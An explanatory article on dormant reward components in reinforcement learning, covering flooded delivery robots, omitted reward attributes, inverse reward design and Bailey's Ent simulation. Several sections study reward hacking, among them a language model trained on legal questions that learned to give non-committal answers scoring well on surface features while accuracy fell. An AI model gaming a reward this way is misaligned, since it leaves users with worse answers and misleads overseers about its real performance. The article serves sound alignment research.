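# Dormant reward components: objectives specified in advance and switched on when the environment changes

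## Reward components and what it means for one to be dormant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get as high a numerical score as it can. The agent acts on an environment. At each time step, it receives information about the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function, normally written by a human designer, is the rule that determines this number from what happens at each step. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward, usually over a very large number of steps.

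A designer can write a reward function for a problem without knowing how to solve it. As Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, being able to rate solutions is enough, and the agent may end up better at the task than any person. But designers write with particular situations in mind, and the agent later meets others. Anything the reward function leaves out has no direct influence on the policy, however much the designer cares about it. A dormant reward component lets the reward function account for something that has not happened yet.

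### The score as a sum

The agent maximises a total over time, and in most versions of reinforcement learning later rewards count for less than earlier ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent maximises the expected value of this total. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end. It also limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Roy gives the rule of thumb that this horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

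Each single reward usually has parts of its own. Most reward functions produce one number, Roy observes, by weighing several distinct elements against each other; a self-driving car has to reach its destination, obey traffic law and avoid obstacles. The simplest way to combine such elements is a weighted sum:

R = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each x is a measured quantity, and each θ (theta) is the coefficient, or weight, that sets how much the quantity counts and in which direction. A coefficient and its quantity together form a reward component. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe how a designer turns a loose aim into such a sum. "Minimise time" becomes trip duration in seconds, and "minimise collisions", which is harder to measure, becomes peak acceleration. They keep the sum linear partly so that people can read it and partly to keep the mathematics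 manageable. Any nonlinear relationship goes into the measured quantity instead. For instance, if water harms a robot only above the axles, the designer can count contacts with water above that depth.

Only the ratios between the coefficients matter. Doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves the ranking of the agent's options unchanged. A coefficient of −5 therefore has meaning only relative to the others. If the coefficient per parcel is 1, one unit of what the −5 penalizes cancels the reward from five parcels.

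### Two ways of contributing nothing

A component is the product of a coefficient and a measure of some phenomenon, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The phenomenon may be absent, as when a warehouse robot has a penalty of −100 for touching fire but works for years in a building where nothing burns. The coefficient can also be zero, as when the same robot logs its battery temperature at every step but the temperature has no weight in the reward.

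On an ordinary day, both components add zero to the score. The fire penalty starts to count as soon as there is a fire. The battery component is multiplied by a coefficient of zero, so it adds nothing even when the battery overheats, until something changes the coefficient.

A reward component is fully dormant when the designer has written it into the reward function, but the phenomenon it refers to is absent and its coefficient is zero or close to it. The term comes from *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), a study of simulated creatures that revise their own rewards. Before the component matters, the phenomenon must appear and the coefficient must change. Activation is the change by which the component begins to affect the reward. If the coefficient is exactly zero, the phenomenon's appearance alone does not activate the component.

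"Close to zero" is in the definition for a practical reason. Some rules for changing a coefficient multiply it by a factor, and no factor will shift an exact zero. Other rules look at how much reward the component has earned so far, which for a zero coefficient is always nothing. A tiny starting value gives such rules something to work on without altering what the agent does. (Bailey's own test of a dormant reward started from 0.001.)

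### What the designer must supply, and what can wait

Dormancy postpones one decision, the value of the coefficient. Most of the others still have to come first.

The reward function needs a way to detect the phenomenon, which is harder to provide than it seems. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked with a simulated robot that learns on grass and dirt and later meets lava. In their easier experiments the robot had a ready-made indicator for lava, which they call unrealistic because designers don't build indicators for terrain they haven't planned for. In a harder version, the designer forgets that lava might exist. A classifier that knows only dirt, grass and the target then has to label each lava cell as one of those, and it sometimes chooses the target. A water component has the same problem if the robot's camera software mistakes a flooded street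 for smooth asphalt. The measured quantity stays at zero even in a foot of water, so the component has no effect whatever its coefficient.

The agent must also have actions that affect the phenomenon. If every route has the same amount of water and the agent cannot wait for the water to drain, the water component adds the same amount to every option and does not change the agent's choice.

The rule for changing the coefficient needs evidence from outside the current reward function. While the coefficient is zero, a trip through water earns the same reward as the same trip on a dry street, so the rewards alone give no reason to change it. The evidence could be repair bills, a human complaint or, in a population like Bailey's, which individuals live long enough to have offspring. The designer has to choose the source of evidence and the size of the adjustments, and a poor choice can make the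 whole scheme fail.

The designer can leave the sign and size of the coefficient open. Water might ruin the motor, or it might help by rinsing grit from the wheels. Leaving the sign open affects how the weights are fitted. The procedure Shi and Knox propose starts by default from weights between 0 and 1, which assumes that the designer has defined each quantity so that more of it is better. A designer who doesn't know whether water is good or bad can't do that, and needs their alternative starting range of −1 to 1.

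A designer who can name a phenomenon, detect it and provide actions that affect it may also be able to set its coefficient in advance. Shi and Knox offer a way to do so before the phenomenon exists. Their method fits weights by asking people to choose between invented courses of events, so the questions can cover a flood that has not happened. But the answers can only be as good as the respondents' knowledge of what water does to the particular machine. Where people have this knowledge, a fixed coefficient is simpler and probably better. A dormant component makes sense in the narrower case where the designer can name and measure a phenomenon but does not yet know how much weight to give it.

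### A delivery robot and a flood

In February 2026, a woman in West Hollywood filmed a sidewalk delivery robot pushing through a flooded street and struggling to get up the curb. The robot eventually backed up and found its way out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A delivery robot battles the elements in West Hollywood* (2026). To compare reward functions, we can use a hypothetical robot that makes the arithmetic easier.

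This robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses 0.2 for each unit of energy it uses. It has two routes. One runs along a low street and gives 3 parcels for 5 units of energy. The other runs over higher ground and gives 2 parcels for the same energy. Some day the low street will flood, and from then on each trip along it will involve 2 contacts with water. Call them the wet route and the dry route, after what the flood does to them. The trips are short enough to ignore discounting within a trip, and the reward for a whole trip is

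R = 1 × parcels − 0.2 × energy + θ × water contacts

The designer can choose among three versions of this function: one with no water component, one with a water component whose θ is fixed at −5, and one with a water component whose θ is set to 0, with a rule that can change it.

Before the flood, the wet route scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the dry route scores 2 − 1 = 1 under all three functions, because zero contacts multiplied by any coefficient is zero. Every other route the robot might try in dry weather also scores the same under all three. The learning process therefore receives identical numbers whichever function is used, and no test on dry streets, however long, could reveal which one the robot has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly observe that in a training world without lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour.

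Once the street floods, the scores separate.

| Water component | Wet route before the flood | Wet route after the flood | Dry route, before and after | Better route after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wet |
| Fixed at −5 | 2 | −8 | 1 | Dry |
| Starts at 0, with an update rule | 2 | 2 + 2θ | 1 | Wet until θ falls below −0.5 |

The threshold is −0.5 because the wet route now scores 2 + 2θ, which is less than the other route's score of 1 only when θ is below −0.5. With ten water contacts instead of two, a coefficient just below −0.1 would be enough, and with one contact it would have to fall below −1. How far the coefficient has to move before the agent switches routes therefore depends on the number of contacts and on how much reward the agent would give up by switching, which here is one point.

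Suppose that the update rule lowers θ by 0.1 whenever a mechanic finds water damage after a trip. Five damaging trips bring θ to −0.5, where the two routes tie. The sixth brings it to −0.6, and the wet route drops to 0.8, below the dry route. By then the robot has been in the water twelve times. If each contact causes only a little rust, the delay does little harm. If a single contact destroys the motor, the robot never makes a second trip, and the designer should have used the fixed penalty. A rule with bigger steps would make the robot switch sooner, but it would also make it abandon a good street after one mistaken inspection.

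Even a coefficient of −0.6 only changes which route scores higher. The robot must keep learning after its release for its policy to change too. If its policy were frozen, it would keep driving into the flood however θ changed.

The fixed penalty also has a drawback on milder days. Suppose the flood has drained and left one harmless puddle on the low street. The wet route then scores 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, so the robot takes the dry route and delivers one parcel fewer on every trip for as long as the puddle lasts. Experience won't correct this, because the reward function is fixed.

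Giving water its own component is useful because the penalty then arrives at the moment of contact. Without that component, the robot might still learn to avoid water after ruining enough motors, since it can't deliver parcels with a ruined motor. But that loss has to reach the policy through the discounted total. If the motor fails 500 steps after contact, at γ = 0.99 each lost parcel has a weight of less than 0.01 when the robot turns into the flooded street, and a parcel a few steps away easily outweighs that.

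### Fixed functions, dormant components and expansion

The robot with no water component and the robot with θ fixed at −5 behave in opposite ways in the flood, but both have a fixed reward function, meaning that its components and coefficients never change. They differ only in whether someone thought of water beforehand and guessed a coefficient for it. Each robot's policy can still adapt, but the objective it pursues stays the same.

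With dormant components, the list of components is complete from the start, but some of the coefficients are not settled. The alternative, expansion, leaves the list open, so the reward function starts without a water component and a person or an automatic procedure adds one after water turns up. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, dealt with floods in roughly that order. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It issued a software update but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car did the same. The update may not have changed a reward function, but as with expansion, the remedy came after the first accident.

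Under expansion, the delivery robot starts with no water component, so the wet route scores 2 in the flood until one is added. If the new component has a coefficient of −5, the routes then score as they do under the fixed penalty. If it starts with a coefficient of 0 and an update rule, the robot is in the same position as the dormant version on the first day of the flood and still has to learn the penalty for water. Bailey presents expansion and dormant rewards as the two ways to prepare for novelty, and remarks that expansion becomes more like the dormant design the more one knows about which rewards may be needed in the future.

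## What happens to things a reward function leaves out

The delivery robot without a water component drives through the flood because water makes no difference to its score. This indifference can be harmless. For example, a robot that gets no reward for sparing flower beds may never go near one. The danger is greater when the thing left out competes with something the robot is rewarded for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the robot can then reduce the omitted thing to its lowest possible level.

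### Competing for the same resource

The model describes the world with L numbers called attributes, each measuring something the designer cares about. Utility, the value of a state of the world to the designer, rises whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources stop all the attributes from rising together, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The reward function includes only J of the L attributes and rises whenever any of those J rises. The only assumption about the robot is that it moves through possible states of the world and eventually makes the reward as high as possible.

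If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward function omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the reward function and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad. An example with two attributes shows when it is bad. Delivery robots share a town's sidewalks with pedestrians. The town cares about deliveries and ease of walking, and the value of any state is the sum of the two. There are 100 units of sidewalk space, and raising either attribute to level s takes s² units, so each additional level takes more space than the one before. Ease of walking can also drop below zero, when robots block ramps and doorways, and each unit below zero frees one more unit of space. The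 reward function includes only deliveries.

| Deliveries (the robots' reward) | Ease of walking | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | −21 | −10 |
| 20 | −300 | −280 |

The robots work down from the top row because each row gives them a higher reward than the one above. The town gains a little at first, but once deliveries pass 8, it is worse off than at the start. The robots stop at a value of 10 if ease of walking cannot fall below 0, and at −280 if it can fall as far as −300.

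The main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully maximises the reward will end up at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The result holds for every incomplete reward function in the model and every method of optimisation. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The usual reason is diminishing returns, where each further unit of resource used on an attribute adds less utility as the attribute grows, until the gain no longer justifies the loss in other attributes.

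The paper's example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

The theorem matters less where its assumptions fail. It assumes that every attribute competes with every other, but many things have no connection to a robot's task. It also assumes that the robot never stops optimising. Training usually does stop, and a robot that stopped at 7 deliveries would have left the town better off.

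### A coefficient still at zero

If the town's designer had included ease of walking in the reward function with a coefficient of 0, every number in the table would be the same. The theorem therefore applies to a component whose coefficient is still zero after the phenomenon it concerns has appeared.

Before the phenomenon appears, the robot has nothing to deplete. Once it appears, the robot may trade it away for reward for as long as its coefficient stays at zero. A more capable robot can trade away more of it before the coefficient changes, so the speed of the update rule has to match the speed of the robot as well as the severity of the damage.

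A coefficient close to zero gives little more protection than a coefficient of zero, so the protection has to come from the update rule. With Bailey's starting value of 0.001 on ease of walking and a floor of −300, the town's robots would score 20 − 0.3 = 19.7 in the bottom row, against 10 if they stopped where ease of walking reaches zero, so they would still go to the bottom. They would stop pushing ease of walking below zero only at a coefficient of nearly 0.05. At 0.5 they would settle at about 8.9 deliveries and 4.5 for walking, with a value to the town of 13.4.

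In other settings, a small coefficient can determine the agent's behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the agent gets a small reward for something useful only as a means to the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It earns a higher average reward by staying at the means and collecting the small reward repeatedly. A designer who wants a near-zero coefficient to be harmless therefore has to check how often the agent could collect the corresponding reward.

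### Limiting impact and revising the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the robots hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in reward is also a gain in utility. If the town starts with 3 for deliveries and 8 for walking, it is using 9 + 64 = 73 of its 100 units of space, and the robots can raise deliveries to 6 without taking anything from pedestrians. They then have to stop, although moving a little space from walking to deliveries would still help the town.

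This would probably be hard to build, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A designer who has already written a dormant component at least has a sensor for one of them. But holding a new phenomenon at its original level means avoiding it completely. The delivery robot would have to detour around every puddle to keep its water contacts at zero.

Alternatively, the designer can revise the reward function at regular intervals, each time looking at the state of the world and then either sending the robot a reward function or switching the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot could wreck an omitted attribute between inspections for a trivial gain in reward. Against the worst possible robot, the designer's best move is therefore to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an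 omitted attribute only as far as it must to free resources for the rewarded ones.

With such a robot, the designer can make steady progress by rewarding whichever attributes currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. In the town, an attribute at level s brings 1/(2s) for each extra unit of space. At the start that is 1/12 for deliveries and 1/16 for walking, so the designer rewards deliveries. The two rates become equal when both attributes reach about 7.07, and the designer should then switch the robots off. If the next inspection comes only when deliveries have reached 9, the value to the town has already dropped to about 13.4. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react in time.

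Neither remedy alone is certain to reach the best possible state, but combining them does reach it in the model, under some further conditions on the shape of the utility and the constraint. The designer repeatedly rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, while the robot keeps all the others unchanged.

Revising the reward in this way is much like switching dormant components on and off, because the designer knows all L attributes from the start and changes which of them have a coefficient above zero. But the designer also has to watch the attributes that are switched off and know what each is worth. A dormant component with an automatic rule relies on evidence from experience instead of that judgement, so how well it works depends on the quality of the evidence.

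### When a shorter reward function is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop the assumptions about resources and diminishing returns and ask when someone can optimise an imperfect reward function without any risk of making things worse. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total reward under one and lowers it under the other.

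In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward function leaves out only the kitchen, a plan that scores higher is never worse for the owner than one that scores lower. If it leaves out the bedroom too, the robot scores 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values at 2. The paper offers the intuition that omissions are acceptable as long as all the omitted items together matter less than any single item that remains. But meeting this condition isn't always enough. If the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1.5 and the reward function leaves out the last, the robot scores 3 for cleaning only the first room and 2 for cleaning the other two, which the owner values at 3.5.

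The result is stricter when the robot may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. Two reward functions are then safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same total reward.

The flooded street shows why so few pairs of reward functions are unhackable. With θ = −5, the wet route scores −8, the dry route scores 1 and staying in the depot scores 0. With θ = −4, the wet route scores −6 and the ranking stays the same. But if the robot takes the wet route on one trip in eight and the dry route on the rest, it averages −0.125 with θ = −5, which is worse than staying in the depot, and +0.125 with θ = −4, which is better. Because that comparison reverses, a modest error in one coefficient is enough to make the pair hackable.

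Whether a pair is hackable also depends on the environment, which matters for dormant components. The robot cannot exploit the difference between a coefficient of 0 and one of −5 while the streets are dry, but it can after the flood, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

Skalse and colleagues warn that their definition may be too strict. It classes two reward functions as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite ways, even policies that training would be very unlikely to find, so a hackable pair does not guarantee that hacking will happen. If the robot can choose only from a finite set of policies, safe and non-trivial pairs always exist, as long as the policies differ in what they do. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

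Omissions also cause trouble in language models. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small workshop study, describes a model trained on legal questions with a reward for surface features of the answer and no penalty for being non-committal. Under such a reward, the best strategy is to give a non-committal answer. On 84 held-out examples, the rewarded features became more common after training, while accuracy fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a wider pattern, which the town's robots also follow. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later the model reaches kinds of output for which the reward is a poor guide.

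But an inaccurate reward function can occasionally work better than an accurate one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that an agent can spend an arbitrarily long time producing mediocre outputs under an accurate reward. Scoring those outputs too low helps the agent move on to good ones.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, doubt that earlier catastrophe scenarios, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, would be hard to avoid. They observe that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually change the objective once they have seen the problem. Their own argument is about how much information a designer would have to supply before the agent starts.

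They begin with two baselines. A humanoid robot with an untrained policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with disastrous results. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold set between these two. Let I be the number of bits of information that the reward function carries about what the designer wants. For an agent capable enough to find the best policy for its reward function, avoiding catastrophe requires

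I ≥ (1/p) × d

Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The quantity d measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of maximising a random objective, and it grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because any particular safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to supply many alternatives.

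The bound depends heavily on its inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 and the value for a random objective is 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The prohibitive amounts in the paper come from supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. For d to be that large, safe outcomes must be an almost unimaginably small share of all outcomes.

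The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This is false for a water component, which is useful because one coefficient covers every street and every flood. The paper extends the theorem to outcomes that come in groups of equal value and argues that the burden stays large, but it leaves other forms of generalisation to later work. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in specifying values, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic reward function, but it describes the one in the proof as "not particularly natural".

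Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can rule out any single failure after identifying it, but the possible failures are too many to list in advance. Dormant components help only with the failures the designer has listed. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to dormant components, because it covers objectives that stay fixed from the start. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating to reduce the burden, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

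### Reading the reward function as evidence

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares gaps in reward functions with gaps in contracts. People who draw up contracts cannot think of every contingency, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. Sometimes they leave a term open on purpose and plan to settle it when they know more, much as a designer leaves the coefficient of a dormant component at zero. Contracts still work fairly well because courts, reputation and ordinary decency fill in the missing terms. If a client pays a mover for each box carried across a room and a vase later appears in the way, the mover walks around it. The analogy fails for a robot rewarded for moving boxes, because it has no such institutions or norms to complete its instructions. The robot also does not bargain over its reward as a worker bargains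 over pay, and it starts with no interests apart from those its designer gives it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a way for the robot to work out some of the missing terms, called inverse reward design. The robot treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the world the designer had in mind. The underlying assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training world. Let θ stand for one possible set of coefficients that the designer might really want. Its probability, given the function the designer wrote, is

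P(θ | written function) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·x̄) / Z(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(θ) is the probability of θ before the robot has seen the written function. The vector x̄ lists the average amount of each measured quantity, such as steps or grass cells, that the robot accumulates in the training world when it follows the written function. θ·x̄ is therefore how good that behaviour would be if θ were what the designer wanted. β is how reliable the robot assumes the designer is. Z(θ) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written, so θ gains probability only if the written function serves it better than the alternatives would have.

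The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in x̄ is zero whatever the reward function. The lava coefficient is therefore multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula and drops out. If the robot's prior beliefs didn't link lava to the other coefficients, its beliefs about lava stay the same. Leaving lava out of the reward function gives the robot no information about lava, because including it would have changed nothing in training.

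Suppose the training world has two routes to the target, one of 6 steps over dirt and one of 4 steps, 3 of them on grass. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The robot starts out considering grass coefficients of 0 and −2 equally likely, and does the same for lava coefficients of −10 and +10. The designer could have written a reward function that sends the robot over the grass, but wrote one that sends it over the dirt. With β = 1, this choice raises the probability that the grass coefficient is −2 from 50 to 89 per cent. The two lava coefficients stay at 50 per cent each because neither route crosses lava.

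Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on its uncertainty by drawing a sample of possible coefficients and choosing the path whose worst score across the sample is highest. If a shortcut saves 3 steps and crosses one lava cell, its worst case is 3 − 10 = −7 relative to the longer path, so the robot goes the long way round. If the robot maximised the average reward, it would again treat lava as neutral, because the average of −10 and +10 is 0, and would cross it to save a few steps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the aim as keeping to states where the sampled coefficients give similar rewards.

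Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a measured quantity does not affect a robot that maximises an average, but it can change which path has the best worst case. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Counting the average quantities from training as zero gave better results, and it steers the robot towards paths like those it took before.

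### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot meets lava only after training. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. They compared robots that followed the written reward function literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and counted how many runs touched lava.

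One of the easier versions used the ready-made lava indicator. The other gave the robot two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive into lava because one sensor registered a target there. The cautious robot had no basis for favoring either sensor, so it went to the cell that both registered as the target.

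In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version used a reward function fitted directly to these numbers from 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The other used a classifier trained on the same terrains, with the rewards attached to its labels.

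Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the easy versions and did about as well with the raw numbers, even though nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, because a planner that receives only the label "target" has no information that the cell was unusual. This suggests keeping the raw sensor readings available for a dormant component.

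The evidence comes from simple worlds where the robot can find good paths by explicit planning. The method also needs its candidate reward functions to include one close to what the designer wants. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what the designer wants, and more inference would not help.

### The cost of avoiding everything new

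"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that a robot of this kind also avoids good things it has never encountered, "like a giant pot of gold". In the small calculation above, lava was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, and the robot still avoided it. The cautious delivery robot would go around harmless new things such as a puddle, a newly painted crossing or fallen leaves, and it might not leave the depot if everything in the neighbourhood were new to it.

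How much this matters depends on how often new things turn up and how many of them are dangerous. Detours do little harm in a building where one strange object appears a year, but on city streets they could do more harm than the accidents they prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution to be for the robot to ask the designer, since it can use its uncertainty to judge where a question would be worthwhile.

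*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops this idea for robots that learn from human teaching. The method sorts a task's measurable features into those the teaching has settled, those that matter but remain open, and those that are irrelevant. A language model helps filter out the irrelevant ones, and the robot settles the open ones by asking people to choose between possible behaviours. For the delivery robot, the filter might discard the painted crossing, and a question or two might settle how to treat the puddle. If the filter wrongly discards water, the robot loses the caution it needs around puddles. The robot also never asks about a feature missing from the original list.

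Neither a robot with a dormant component nor a cautious robot knows the coefficient for water. The first assumes it is zero until damage shows otherwise, while the cautious robot assumes the worst plausible value and stays out of the water. The cautious robot is safer at first, but it gains no experience of water, so it will keep avoiding a harmless puddle until somebody tells it that the puddle is harmless.

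## A simulated population that revises its own rewards

In Bailey's simulation, coefficients change depending on which individuals survive to have offspring, without anyone inspecting the damage or correcting the coefficients. Most of the experiments start with an active component that has the wrong coefficient. The final experiment applies the same method to a dormant component.

### The Ents and their world

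The simulated creatures, called Ents, are spheres that move on a flat surface. Light feeds plants, and the Ents bite the plants to get energy. They spend energy on staying alive, moving, growing and almost everything else they do. An Ent that runs out of energy burns its own body mass and dies once it has lost too much. Ents can also eat each other. An Ent that neither starves nor gets eaten dies of old age after about 200 simulated seconds (10,000 time steps).

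An Ent that is large enough and has enough stored energy can become fertile. If a genetically similar Ent then touches it, the fertile Ent becomes the mother and the other the father. The mother supplies the energy for reproduction, and the offspring immediately appears next to the mother with enough energy to live about 10 seconds without eating. Ents have no sexes, so the same Ent can be a mother one time and a father another. Genes set traits such as body size and maximum lifespan. Bailey can stop genetic evolution by giving each offspring an exact copy of its mother's genes.

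All the Ents share one policy, a neural network. At each step, the network receives what an Ent can sense, such as nearby objects and its own energy level, and selects actions such as turning, biting or picking something up. Bailey trains the network on the experience of every living Ent using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

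Bailey first trained the policy under mild conditions and restarted the world whenever the population died out. Early populations soon collapsed because the Ents had not learned to eat and reproduce, but eventually births kept pace with deaths. In the experiments that followed, a run ended when the last Ent died, so the policy could not improve by trying again after an extinction.

### The seven reward components

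At each time step, an Ent's reward is

R = θ_food × food eaten + θ_offspring × offspring + θ_pain × pain + θ₁ΔC₁ + θ₂ΔC₂ + θ₃ΔC₃ + θ₄ΔC₄

Each ΔC is the net change in how much an Ent holds of a currency, Bailey's term for something it can give to others. C₁ is processed food, C₂ stands for a service such as grooming, C₃ stands for a skill such as playing music, and C₄ is coins. The experiments are about the coins. The Ents also exchanged the other currencies, but without any major consistent trend.

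Bailey chose the starting coefficients by trial and error: 1 for offspring, 0.3 for food, 0.3 for coins, 0.1 for each of the other currencies and −1 for pain. An Ent that dies before its maximum age therefore gets a reward of −1.

The pain coefficient stays at −1 throughout, while the other six can change. This gives the others a fixed reference point, so a coin coefficient of 0.3 always means that between three and four coins make up for an early death. The drawback is that the population can revise how bad an early death is only by changing all six of the other coefficients.

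### How RULE changes the coefficients

For each of the six adjustable components, an Ent inherits a coefficient and a set of expectations from its mother. The expectations give the total reward an Ent should have earned from that component by a given age, in bands of 20 seconds. To get the first set, Bailey ran the simulation for 10,000 seconds with the policy and coefficients fixed, until the average expectations settled.

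From then on, the algorithm, Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE), works as follows:

1. Throughout its life, each Ent keeps a separate running total of the reward from each component.
2. When the Ent becomes a mother, RULE compares each total with the expectation for the mother's current age.
3. If the total is above the expectation, RULE raises both the coefficient and the expectation by fixed steps. If the total is below the expectation, it lowers both. If they are equal, it leaves both alone.
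4. The offspring inherits the revised values.

Suppose a mother gives birth at the age of 90 seconds, having collected 8 coins at 0.3 each. Her total of 2.4 is below the expectation of 3 that she inherited, so her offspring's coin coefficient drops by one step of 0.0114, from 0.3 to 0.2886. If she had collected 11 coins and earned 3.3, the offspring's coefficient would have risen to 0.3114. The size of the gap makes no difference, so a mother one coin short of the expectation passes on the same change as a mother with no coins. To get from 0.3 to 0.03, a line of descent needs at least 24 more downward steps than upward ones.

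The expectation has to change with the coefficient. An offspring with a higher coin coefficient gets more reward from the same number of coins. If its expectation did not rise too, it could exceed that expectation without changing its behaviour, and its own offspring would get a still higher coefficient. This is probably why Bailey found that coefficients always went to their maximum or minimum when the steps were too large. The experiments use steps small enough to avoid this.

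The changes have a direction because some Ents have more offspring than others. The comparison itself doesn't favour useful behaviour, and a mother that wasted half its life on coins still passes on a higher coin coefficient. Suppose ten Ents collect more coins than expected and have one offspring each as mothers, while ten others collect fewer and have 1.5 each on average. Of the 25 offspring, 10 inherit a raised coefficient and 15 a lowered one, so the average falls by a fifth of a step. Bailey describes this as effectively a majority vote, though Ents that never become mothers aren't counted in it.

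The vote changes behaviour only indirectly, because the shared policy does not take an Ent's own coefficients as input. An Ent with a high coin coefficient acts like any other Ent in the same situation. But its rewards go into the shared training, so the policy shifts for everyone as the average coefficient falls. When genes do not evolve, differences between mothers must therefore come largely from luck, such as being born near a pile of coins.

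### A rising supply of coins

Coins are useless to the Ents. They provide no energy, and collecting them takes time that could go to eating or mating. But because each coin brings a reward of 0.3, the Ents learned to chase them during initial training, when Bailey dropped 10 coins into the world every 10 seconds.

Bailey held the policy and coefficients fixed and tested ten constant rates of coin supply, with ten runs at each, to find out how many coins a population could withstand. Rates up to 30 coins per 10 seconds had no effect on survival. At 50 or more, the population always died out, and between those rates the risk of extinction increased with the supply. Collapse could be sudden, because each death left more coins for every survivor to chase.

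In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 coins per 10 seconds and rose steadily at one of two rates. At the faster rate, it passed the always-fatal level of 50 after about 2,900 seconds and reached 150 after 10,000 seconds. At the slower rate, it passed 50 after about 4,100 seconds and reached 107 after 10,000 seconds. Runs could last up to 20,000 seconds. The table gives the number of surviving populations and, where none survived, the average time to extinction.

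| Condition | Faster increase | Slower increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Fixed policy, evolving genes | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Continued learning | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Continued learning, evolving genes | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Continued learning with RULE | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Continued learning with RULE, evolving genes | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 |

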